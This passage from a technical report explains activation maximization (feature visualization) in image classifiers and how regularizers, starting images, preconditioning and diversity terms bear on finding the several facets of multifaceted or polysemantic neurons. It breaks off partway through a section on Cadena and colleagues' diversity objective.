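# Polysemantic and multifaceted neurons in activation maximization

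## What activation maximization does and what a neuron can respond to

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what one part of a trained neural network responds to. An experimenter picks the part, often a single artificial neuron, and searches for an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible. When the network processes images, the result is a picture, and researchers usually call the method feature visualization. A picture full of dog fur suggests that the neuron detects dog fur. Neuroscientists did something similar with living cells much earlier. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. With an artificial network, the experimenter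 doesn't have to guess which images to try, because calculus shows how to change the image to strengthen the response.

An image network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer using learned weights and outputs one number, its activation. In a convolutional network, the type that most of this research has used, a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and the neurons that share a filter form a channel. A classifier ends with a class score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In this report, a *unit* is any of these values that a search can increase: the activation of one neuron, the activation of a channel summed over all positions, or a class score before the softmax. Channels are a common choice for the inner layers. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on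 activation maximization, points out that a network can have millions of neurons and that looking at a picture for each would take too long.

Using the score before the softmax matters because the probabilities after it add up to one. A search can therefore raise the probability of "bell pepper" by lowering the scores of all the other classes, without putting any more pepper into the picture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better images from the raw scores, though they leave open whether this is the reason or whether the softmax makes optimization harder. But according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, so the picture may not show what distinguishes the chosen unit from units for similar classes.

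### The objective and one run of the search

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named activation maximization. A first-layer neuron is easy to interpret because its weights attach directly to pixels and form a picture. A deeper neuron's weights don't form one, so Erhan and colleagues looked for the input that maximizes the neuron's activation among all inputs with the same norm, or overall size. Without this limit, the search could raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. They tried the method on two types of network, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images.

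Later work mostly replaces the fixed norm with a penalty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the objective in what is now the usual form, here with slightly simpler symbols:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[\,a_{l,j}(x) - R(x)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $a_{l,j}(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$ for that image, and $R(x)$ is the regularizer, a penalty that keeps the search near natural-looking inputs. The solution $x^{*}$ is the image that maximizes the activation minus the penalty.

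Take as an example the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes. The search starts from an image $x_0$ of random pixels, and the network computes the bell pepper score for it. Backpropagation, the same procedure that serves to train networks, then works back through the layers and yields the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, for instance how much the score would rise if a given pixel became slightly redder. The search changes all pixels a little in the direction that raises the score and lowers the penalty:

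$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The constants $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ set the sizes of the two steps. Some versions have no explicit formula for $R$ and instead blur the image slightly at each step. The new image goes into the network, and the cycle repeats until the score passes some threshold or a set number of steps has run. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each picture. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search may not reach the unit's highest possible activation, because the activation has many local peaks as a function of the pixels. The search climbs one of them, and the starting image can determine which one.

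### Why a free search ends in noise

Without $R$, the score still rises, but the resulting image is useless. In the bell pepper run shown in Nguyen and colleagues' survey, the final image is high-frequency noise, meaning that colours change sharply from one pixel to the next, yet CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper.

The noise has several partial explanations. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) note that the set of all possible images is so vast that a search can satisfy the objective with an image nobody would recognize. The gradient also contributes. Many networks shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, and Olah and colleagues show that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that reaches the pixels. They think this is an important part of the cause but say they do not fully understand the rest. The noise also seems to be related to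 adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberate alteration. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained against such alterations show the noise less often.

Some fine patterns that look like errors of the search may be part of what the unit uses. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that networks can generalize well while using high-frequency cues that people cannot make out. Even if the patterns are real cues, an image that people cannot interpret is a poor explanation of the unit.

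The problem is worse in newer architectures. Fel and colleagues used the method of Olah and colleagues to produce ten images from a vision transformer for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of these classifiers. They averaged the images' frequency spectra and found much more energy in the high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs, a difference they had not seen in older networks such as VGG. The problem also occurs in image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted the method to the generator Stable Diffusion. On every channel used for tuning, the search collapsed into high-frequency noise unless it started from an image that already looked plausible.

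### From no constraint to real photographs

Much of the research since 2009 has gone into regularizers. Olah and colleagues place them on a scale by how tightly they constrain the search, from unconstrained search to dataset examples. A dataset example is a real image chosen from a collection because it activates the unit to a given degree, so the search is limited to existing images.

Frequency penalties constrain the search weakly. A common one, total variation, subtracts the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels from the objective. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges, which are high-frequency too. A milder variant smooths the gradient instead of the image, so fine detail can still form where the gradient consistently favours it over many steps.

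Other methods shift the image by a few pixels, rotate it or rescale it at random before each update, so a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its advantage. Olah and colleagues found that even small jitters help a good deal, and they combined them with a search over the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Fel and colleagues found that no number of such transformations was enough on newer networks. They instead break the image into waves of different frequencies, fix the strength of each wave at its average over natural images, and let the search change only how the waves line up. This hard constraint is simple and needs no second network.

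A learned generator constrains the search more tightly. The generator is a separate network that turns a short code into a realistic image, and the search changes the code instead of the pixels. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes, the code has 4,096 numbers, and the search maximizes the unit's activation on the generator's output minus a penalty on the code. The resulting images look far more like photographs, but they vary little and tend to resemble the nine real images that activate the unit most.

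Weak constraints allow inputs that the network would never meet in use. Strong constraints give natural images but make it hard to tell whether the content comes from the unit or the generator. If the picture for a "candle" unit shows a candle on a table, the unit may respond to the table, or the generator may have learned to draw tables under candles. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators for this reason. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, raise the same objection and replace maximization with a search for an image whose pattern of activations in earlier layers matches the pattern produced by a set of real reference images. This gives cleaner pictures on recent networks, but the result depends on the choice of reference images.

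### Optimized images against dataset examples

Researchers can also study a neuron with real images instead of searching for an optimized one. Real images are natural by construction, and a researcher can look at weak responses as well as strong ones. But objects often appear together in photographs. If the images that most excite a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, *Learned Features* observes, nobody can tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. An optimized image can separate the two, because a ball that does not raise the activation need not appear in it. A collection of real images may also lack one that would have been informative.

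Photographs have helped people predict a channel's responses better than optimized images have. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel of the classifier Inception V1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite that channel strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized references, made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with photographs; chance was 50%. Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users of such explanations mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That seems right for a classifier in ordinary use, but less so for someone who wants to know how a unit behaves on inputs unlike the dataset.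 The two test photographs also came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, so both percentages are closer to a best case than to everyday accuracy.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared, layer by layer, the activations from images optimized for Inception V1's class scores with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. An optimized image can therefore reach a high class score by a path through the network that photographs of the class hardly use. The comparison covered one visualization method on one network, so it does not show that every regularizer has this problem, but it is a good reason to keep dataset examples beside any optimized image.

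### What a unit can respond to

A unit can stand for more than one thing, although the word "detects" has so far suggested otherwise. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel, even if no single unit is devoted to it. A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to only one concept. For example, a channel that fires only for roses would be monosemantic.

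A *multifaceted* unit responds to several visibly different forms of one concept, called its facets. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 paper gives the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to a shop front seen from the car park and to rows of produce. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cat faces and car bodies. Polysemantic units may result from *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (one per neuron), so the directions that stand for those features must overlap.

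The line between multifaceted and polysemantic neurons depends on how broadly one defines a concept. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe one channel as polysemantic, and its strongest dataset examples were all animals, including dogs, cats and bears. Someone who counts "animal" as a single concept could call that channel multifaceted, but a unit that responds to cats and cars would still be polysemantic.

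A maximum can therefore fail to show the intended concept in three ways. First, it may be noise that the network happens to respond to. Second, it may show only some facets of the concept, such as the shop front without the produce, or blend them. The 2016 paper suggests that blending happens because the objective doesn't specify which bell pepper to draw, so one area of the image may develop towards a green pepper and another towards a red one. Third, the unit may respond to unrelated concepts, and the image can then show only one of them or combine them into an object that does not exist.

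Better regularizers reduce noise, but they do much less to recover a missing facet or concept. If a neuron responds to both shop fronts and produce, a flawless image of a shop front is a correct search result even though it leaves out the produce. The discussion below covers neurons with several facets and neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

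## Why the starting image decides which maximum is found

Gradient ascent uses only the effect of very small changes to the current image, so it ends at a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change can increase. Another image may activate the unit much more, but the search can't reach it if getting there means passing through images with lower activation. When a unit responds to several facets of a concept, each facet can have its own local maximum, and the starting image largely determines which one the search finds.

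### Local maxima and basins of attraction

A unit with a single input number, instead of the roughly 150,000 pixel values of a small colour image, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its activation is

$$a(x) = \max\bigl(5-(x+2)^2,\; 4-(x-2)^2\bigr)$$

The unit computes two responses and outputs the larger one. Let $x=-2$ stand for a perfect shop front, which gives an activation of 5, and $x=2$ for perfect rows of produce, which give 4. The two responses are equal at $x=0.125$, where the activation is only about 0.48. Below that point the shop-front response is larger, so gradient ascent moves towards $x=-2$, while above it the produce response is larger, so gradient ascent moves towards $x=2$.

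With a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at 0 moves to −0.4, −0.72 and −0.98, and ends at −2. A search that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.6, 0.88 and 1.10, and ends at 2. The *basin of attraction* of a local maximum is the set of starting inputs from which the search climbs to it. In this example, starting inputs below 0.125 are in the basin of the maximum at −2, and those above 0.125 are in the basin of the maximum at 2.

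Someone who runs the search once, from 0.25, gets produce with an activation of 4 and no hint that a shop front would have scored 5. Starting from 0 gives the higher value but no trace of produce, because the smaller response affects neither the output nor the gradient. (A unit that adds its responses, instead of taking the larger one, can favour a blend; the discussion of superposition below deals with that case.)

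The higher maximum doesn't always have the larger basin. Replacing $(x+2)^2$ with $9(x+2)^2$ in the formula narrows the shop-front peak but keeps its height at 5, and the boundary between the basins moves to about −0.96. Of starting points spread evenly between −4 and 4, 62% now lead to the lower maximum. Similarly, most starting images could lead to a common facet even if a rarer one activates the unit more strongly.

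Repeating the search from random starting images can find facets that a single run misses, but it may take many runs. If a facet's basin contains a fifth of the starting images, five independent runs will all miss it about 33% of the time, and nine runs about 13% of the time. If the basin contains a twentieth, nine runs will all miss it about 63% of the time. The restart experiments described below used two to nine runs.

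### How a network builds a unit with several peaks

Trained networks contain something close to the formula above. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the weights between neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a group of neurons that detect dog heads facing left and right. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for each direction. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both pathways then excite neurons in the next layer, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

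The weights also depend on position. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the area that excites the combined neuron extends in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads fall at the same point.

A unit like this can be expected to have two peaks. A clear left-facing head excites it through one pathway and a clear right-facing head through the other, while an image halfway between them would make the pathways counteract each other. The resulting dip would correspond to the valley at 0.125, although Olah and colleagues did not measure the activation between the two views. They point out that the network could have reached the same result more simply by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. In that case there would be no reason to expect separate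 maxima for left and right.

The formula simplifies the real circuit, in which some connections bypass the two pathways and carry parts of heads directly to the later neurons. The optimized picture for this kind of dog-head unit also shows a geometry that Olah and colleagues call impossible, so one image can apparently satisfy several cases at once. They based their account on reading the weights and had not yet tested it by editing them when they published it.

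### Early evidence for one maximum and for several

The first experiments suggested that the starting image hardly mattered. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit they tested, and most runs produced roughly the same pattern with similar activations. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of its input and should have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses were close to having a single peak on handwritten digits and on image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single maximum, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple.

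For units with several maxima, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. In the example above, the average of −2 and 2 is 0, where the activation is only 1. Keeping only the highest result would leave out the produce. Showing all the results avoids both problems if the runs have found all the maxima.

Evidence that one neuron can have several facets became clearer with larger networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced software that displays every activation in a network while it processes live webcam video. One channel in the fifth layer of their AlexNet-type classifier responded to faces, although none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "face". The nine training images that activated it most all showed people, but the channel also fired for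 a cat in front of the camera and for lions in a photograph. A researcher who looked only at those nine images would have called it a human-face detector, so dataset examples can hide a facet too if they include only the images that activate the channel most.

Yosinski and colleagues also produced optimized images from four random starts for each channel. The images varied more in higher layers, with a large jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole image. They took this as a sign that higher units respond to the same thing under a wider range of changes. However, the published examples are hand-picked, and the regularizer settings also affected how the images looked. They tried 300 random combinations of these settings and kept four, which gave four visibly different styles of picture for the "gorilla"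 class.

### Recovering facets by masking neurons

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, got different facets of a class by changing the route of the gradient. The classifier they used has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which holds the class scores. A neuron in the other two fully connected layers outputs zero unless its total input is positive, and the gradient can't pass through a neuron that outputs zero. The pattern of active and inactive neurons therefore acts as a mask:

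$$\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} = w_c\,\bigl(m_7 W_7^{\top}\, m_6 W_6^{\top}\, m_5\bigr)\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

Here $a_c$ is the score for class $c$, $w_c$ is the vector of weights that lead to it, and $W_6$ and $W_7$ are the weights of the two earlier fully connected layers. $\Phi$ is the output of the last convolutional layer, and $m_5$, $m_6$ and $m_7$ are the masks. In an ordinary search, the current image determines the masks. Wei and colleagues set some of them by hand, so the gradient used only part of the network.

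In one experiment, they grouped a class's training images by their activations in the seventh layer and used each group's mask during the search. The resulting images differed in scale, viewing angle, colour or content. In another, they unmasked only some positions in the last convolutional layer. For "monastery", the upper positions produced domes, the central ones windows and the lowest ones doors, while for "terrier" all positions produced much the same dog's head.

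Their third experiment compared masks with random starts. The masks switched off a random half of the neurons in the sixth and seventh layers, as in dropout, a common training technique. They ran the search from two random images for each of two pairs of masks. Changing the masks altered the object's pose, species, layout or scale, and affected the style more than changing the random start did.

That makes sense if random noise images all lie in roughly the same region, far from every facet. In the one-number example, different starts between 0.5 and 1 all lead to 2. Random starts may likewise lead to the same maximum because they all lie in one basin, even if the unit has others.

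Switching neurons off with masks changes the function that the search maximizes, so the resulting image may not be a maximum of the original class score. Nguyen and colleagues also objected that Wei and colleagues had shown only two facets for each class and had no systematic way to find the rest.

Two images optimized from different starting images can look different without showing two facets. Wei and colleagues ran a related search that looks for an image with the same activations as a given photograph, and started it from copies of the photograph with the colour channels swapped. The six resulting images had wildly different colours, but their activations in the last convolutional layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. The network barely responded to the overall colour, so the search left it unchanged. This is like adding a second input $y$ to the example above that the unit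 ignores, so $y$ keeps its starting value.

### Starting the search from each facet

Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 algorithm, multifaceted feature visualization, leaves the network and the objective alone and changes the starting image. It looks for groups among real images that activate the unit and runs one search from the average of each group. For a class score such as "bell pepper", the collection consists of the roughly 1,300 training images of that class. The steps are:

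1. Run every image through CaffeNet and record its code, the 4,096 activations in the seventh layer.
2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
3. Place the codes on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into $k=10$ clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
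5. For each cluster, average the 15 images closest to its centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages instead of from random noise.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped images by the network's own codes because pixels are a poor guide to content. Two photographs of green peppers on a plant may have few matching pixels but similar seventh-layer activations. They also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 and 200 images and found that 15 worked best, though they do not show the comparison. They used total variation and small random shifts of the image as regularizers.

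A hidden unit has no class to draw images from, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images in a 50,000-image validation set that activated the unit most. For a unit in a fully connected layer, they used the activations of its whole layer as the code. For a unit in a convolutional layer, they used the activations of all channels at one position (384 numbers in the third layer).

### What the algorithm found in each layer

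The class scores gave the clearest results. Maximizing the "bell pepper" score produced a single red pepper on white, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. The "movie theater" images showed rows of seats, and façades by day and by night. The "bow tie" images included a tie on a white background and ties worn by people and cats.

Some "grocery store" images looked like piles of fruit, and CaffeNet gave two of them a higher score for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". Many training photographs of grocery stores also show little besides fruit. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the higher fruit scores to the regularizer and the starting image, since an unrestricted search would almost certainly have made "grocery store" the top label.

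Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the images for one unit differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and then in the number of objects. In higher layers, they also differed in what they showed, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face or a pair of ostriches in the distance. In the sixth and seventh layers, however, many images appeared to mix several objects, as in a unit they describe as responding to "something underwater". In the final layer, the images again showed separate facets of a single class.

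Even for class scores, the starting image did not always determine the result. Many photographs of leopards and lizards strongly activate the "ostrich" score. When Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of a cluster that contained mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, the search still produced ostriches. The ostrich basin is evidently large. This is also evidence that the method does more than sharpen its starting image.

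### Starts between two facets

To find out what happens between two facets, Nguyen and colleagues mixed two photographs from different clusters of a class in varying proportions and ran the search from each mixture. In one pair, the first photograph showed large ostrich heads against a blue sky and the second showed distant ostriches on a grassy plain. The optimized images usually showed one scene or the other, not a combination, as we would expect if the two facets lie in separate basins.

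However, the search did not preserve the details of the starting image. Even when it started from an unmixed photograph, it redrew the ostriches and changed their number. This bears on why averaged images work. The average may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, one of which the search restores. Nguyen and colleagues think it may instead supply a rough layout of colours that the search fills in. They saw objects come out smaller than their outlines in the average, which fits the layout explanation better, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

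Other pairs gave less clear results. For "fishing reel", one photograph showed a fisherman against water and sky, and the other showed a fish on grass. The two starting images nearest the fisherman produced a close-up of a reel, a common facet that neither photograph showed. The fisherman appeared only from the third starting image on, and Nguyen and colleagues could not explain why.

Peppers were harder still. Starting from a stuffed pepper or a cut-open one, the search produced a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations:

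- Stuffed and whole peppers share so much, such as colour and shiny skin, that the starting image gives too little guidance.
- The network never learned to connect the stuffing with the class, so the class score has no maximum for stuffed peppers.
- Whole peppers are much more common in the training images, which gives them a larger basin and steeper gradients.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But the search failed even when it started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, so if a stuffed-pepper maximum exists, its basin must be too small to include that photograph. It seems at least as likely that no such maximum exists. If so, this failure reveals a part of the object that the unit ignores.

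### Hidden units that always give the same image

Nguyen and colleagues found units in the sixth and seventh layers for which the starting image made almost no difference. For one sixth-layer unit, they started one search from the average of a cluster of white photocopiers and another from the average of a cluster of trucks. Both searches produced the same picture, which they describe in one place as a yellow dog and in another as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. One seventh-layer unit always produced an arch, and another always produced a bird like a quail.

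Every starting image that Nguyen and colleagues tried lay in the basin of the same maximum. Photographs of photocopiers, trucks and dogs all strongly activated the yellow-dog unit, though, so this agreement does not prove that the unit responds to only one thing. The unit might still be responding only to some simpler property the photographs share, such as an outline. To check, Nguyen and colleagues applied two methods that mark the pixels responsible for an activation to two such units, one from each layer, but the results were too noisy or ambiguous to settle the question. They also tried to keep the search near its starting point by penalizing changes to the image's code, which did not work in preliminary tests.

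Yosinski and colleagues had reported a large increase in variation at the sixth layer. Nguyen and colleagues used the same trained weights but different regularizers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both groups showed selected units, so we can't tell from their figures whether varied or identical images are more typical of the layer.

### How far the 2016 results reach

The 2016 experiments show that starting images can bring out facets that one random search would miss, but not how often this happens. Nguyen and colleagues chose the figures for hidden units, and many of those for class scores, by hand to display variety. They don't report how many units gave distinct facets or how many clusters led to the facet they came from. They also set the number of clusters by hand. With $k=10$, a unit with three facets will yield near-duplicates, and a unit with thirty will have some of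 them merged. They regard finding the true number as an open problem.

All the results come from CaffeNet, a close relative of the 2012 network AlexNet. CaffeNet's top five predictions did not include the correct label for about 20% of test images. Nguyen and colleagues expected the method to work on other networks and other kinds of input, such as speech, but did not test this.

Another doubt is that Wei and colleagues' green peppers may be green only because the search started from an average of green peppers. This could happen if the "bell pepper" score hardly depends on colour. They could have tested how much of the colour difference came from the unit by changing the colours of the same average and searching again. This doubt doesn't apply to the theatre seats and façades, which differ in much more than colour.

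Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that this method "had limited success", without giving details of what failed. They thought more highly of a later method by Nguyen and colleagues, which samples different images from a learned generator, but found it tricky to use. They preferred to add a diversity term to the objective, rewarding several images for differing from one another.

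### Preconditioning changes the basins but not the maxima

The starting image isn't the only thing that determines where a search ends. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert multiply the gradient by a fixed transformation before each step, which mathematicians call *preconditioning*. The update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,P\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where the matrix $P$ makes the search faster in some directions and slower in others. The activation as a function of the image is unchanged, so every maximum stays in the same place and has the same height. The route changes, though, and so may the basin that contains a given start.

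A version of the earlier example with two inputs shows how. The unit has a maximum of 5 at $(-2,-2)$ and one of 4 at $(2,2)$, and both responses fall off with squared distance as before. The boundary between the basins is now the line $x+y=0.125$. From the start $(4,-6)$, where $x+y=-2$, ordinary gradient ascent goes straight to $(-2,-2)$. If the search instead moves ten times as fast in $y$ as in $x$, then after six steps with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $y$ has risen to about −3.05 while $x$ has only fallen to about 3.32. Their sum is now about 0.27, so the search has crossed the boundary and goes on to $(2,2)$ instead.

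Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe each image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and scale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. They also separate the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. Changing one number in this description alters a pattern across the whole image instead of a single pixel, and high-frequency noise builds up more slowly. The resulting images looked much better and developed faster.

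"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it might eventually have reached the same maxima. But preconditioning still reduced the noise when all other regularizers were switched off, which suggests that it leads to different ones. If a search is still improving when it stops, the resulting image isn't strictly a local maximum, and some of what remains of the starting image may be there only because the search ended early.

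### Restart tests from 2025 and 2026

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximization to a network that predicts how strongly regions of the human brain respond to images and video. For each of seven visual regions, they ran the search from five random starts, looking for an image that raised the region's predicted activity above that of the rest of the cortex. The five runs for each region produced the same type of image and differed only in its arrangement. For the region that responds to faces, for example, every run gave some mixture of eyes, noses and jaw outlines.

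Each of these targets averages the predictions for between 38 and 523 points on the cortex. Averaging could smooth out the separate peaks that individual neurons have, so the result may not apply to single neurons. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face images in their published comparison with the clearest face their method had produced, so only four of the images for that region come from ordinary restarts.

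They found that the order in which the search could add detail had a strong effect. When the search began at low resolution and added finer detail later, the resulting image was much more selective for the face region, with a selectivity ratio of 13.33 instead of 3.59. They attribute this to the search fixing the overall structure before fine patterns become available. The first steps of the search can therefore matter as much as the starting image.

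Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized one channel of the image generator Stable Diffusion at three points in the many-step process that turns noise into a picture. At one point, several random starts all gave butterfly-like shapes. At the other two, the search produced noise that changed with the start. The search raised the channel's peak activation to 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use. The variation at those two points is better evidence of many noisy maxima than of different facets of a concept.

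Runs can differ even when the starting image is the same. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on explaining neural networks, describes six searches for each of several classes, all from one noise image with the same settings and every random seed fixed. The results were similar but not identical. The thesis treats this variation as useful for exploring what a class score has learned, but does not identify its cause. Tiny numerical differences between runs could be enough if the start lies close to a boundary. In the one-number example, starting at 0.124 leads to the shop front and starting at 0.126 leads to the produce.

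## Getting several different images from one neuron

Random restarts can keep finding the same maximum, and starting from clusters of photographs requires photographs of each facet. Some researchers have instead changed what the search maximizes, for example by rewarding several images for differing from one another. Others restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce, and collect many of them.

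### A reward for difference

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimize a batch of images together and add a *diversity term* to the objective. They took its measure of difference from style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another. For each image, they compute the Gram matrix of a layer's channels:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

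Here $\text{layer}_n[x,y,i]$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ in layer $n$. An entry is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

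The function $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix as a list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The minus sign makes the term smaller when the lists are more similar, and the search maximizes this term together with the unit's activation on each image.

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for curves. If the first image has stripes on the left with activation 2 and curves on the right with activation 1, its Gram matrix has the entries (4, 0, 0, 1). Swapping left and right gives the same matrix and a similarity of 1, so the search can't make an image count as different just by swapping the patterns. Putting both patterns on the left gives (4, 2, 2, 1) and a similarity of 0.82. An image with only curves, at activation 2, gives (0, 0, 0, 4) and a similarity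 of 0.24.

Gradient ascent may not reach the batch of images that scores best under the diversity term. The earlier one-number unit has a shop-front peak of 5 at −2 and a produce peak of 4 at 2. Suppose two images are rewarded by $\lambda$ times the distance between them. If both start slightly apart in the shop-front basin and $\lambda=1$, they stop at −2.5 and −1.5, giving two slightly worse shop fronts with a combined score of 10.5. One image at −2.5 and the other at 2.5 would score 13.5, but neither image can cross the valley between the peaks until $\lambda$ exceeds 4.25. At that weight, the two images end beyond −4.1 and 4.1, where the unit hardly responds. The images in a batch can therefore differ while all coming from the same peak, and a strong diversity reward can push them away from anything the unit responds to.

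### Curves, fur and balls

*Feature Visualization* shows the effect on three channels of InceptionV1. For unit 97 in layer mixed4a, the ordinary search gives one image, while the batch shows four different curved facets.

Unit 143 in the same layer is more instructive because the single image is misleading. It shows eyes and edges that curve only downwards, which might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

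Unit 9 in the later layer mixed5a responds to balls, and the batch of images shows several types of ball. At this depth, the diversity term can bring out different kinds of object as well as different textures. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at both the diverse images and the dataset examples from layer 4d onwards, where some units begin to respond to several unrelated concepts.

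Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also note that the reward for difference can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in an image, and that it can separate facets unnaturally. Someone studying the ball unit might want footballs in one image and golf balls or tennis balls in another, but the reward does not specify that division. Olah and colleagues think that grouping real photographs, as Wei and colleagues did, can separate facets more naturally, though it may reveal less about how the network behaves on other data.

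The first objection affects how to read the fur example. If eyes appear in one image of a batch, the diversity term may have put them there. Their absence is better evidence, provided that the activation stayed high, because the unit then evidently does not need them. *Feature Visualization* gives no activation values for these images, so the interpretation depends heavily on the spoon and the other dataset examples.

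There is also no agreed way to measure how different two images are. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how far apart the images should be and in which metric. They also mention that maximizing a second unit at the same time can produce variety without such a metric. For example, maximizing a "bird" unit together with an "apron" unit, and then with a "candles" unit, gives two distinct images of birds. However, the experimenter chooses the second unit, so the difference between the images partly reflects that choice.

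### When a neuron has a ridge instead of separate peaks

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) starts with an example from neuroscience where restarts fail even without separate facets. A complex cell in the visual cortex responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width, whatever their *phase*, which is the position of the light and dark bars. Cadena and colleagues modelled such a cell by pooling several simpler cells with different preferred phases. The model's response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase, but is slightly higher at one phase than at the rest. Gradient ascent tends to end at that phase, as it did in four of their six searches. The resulting picture would look the same for a cell that responds only to that phase.

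To cover the ridge, they maximize

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

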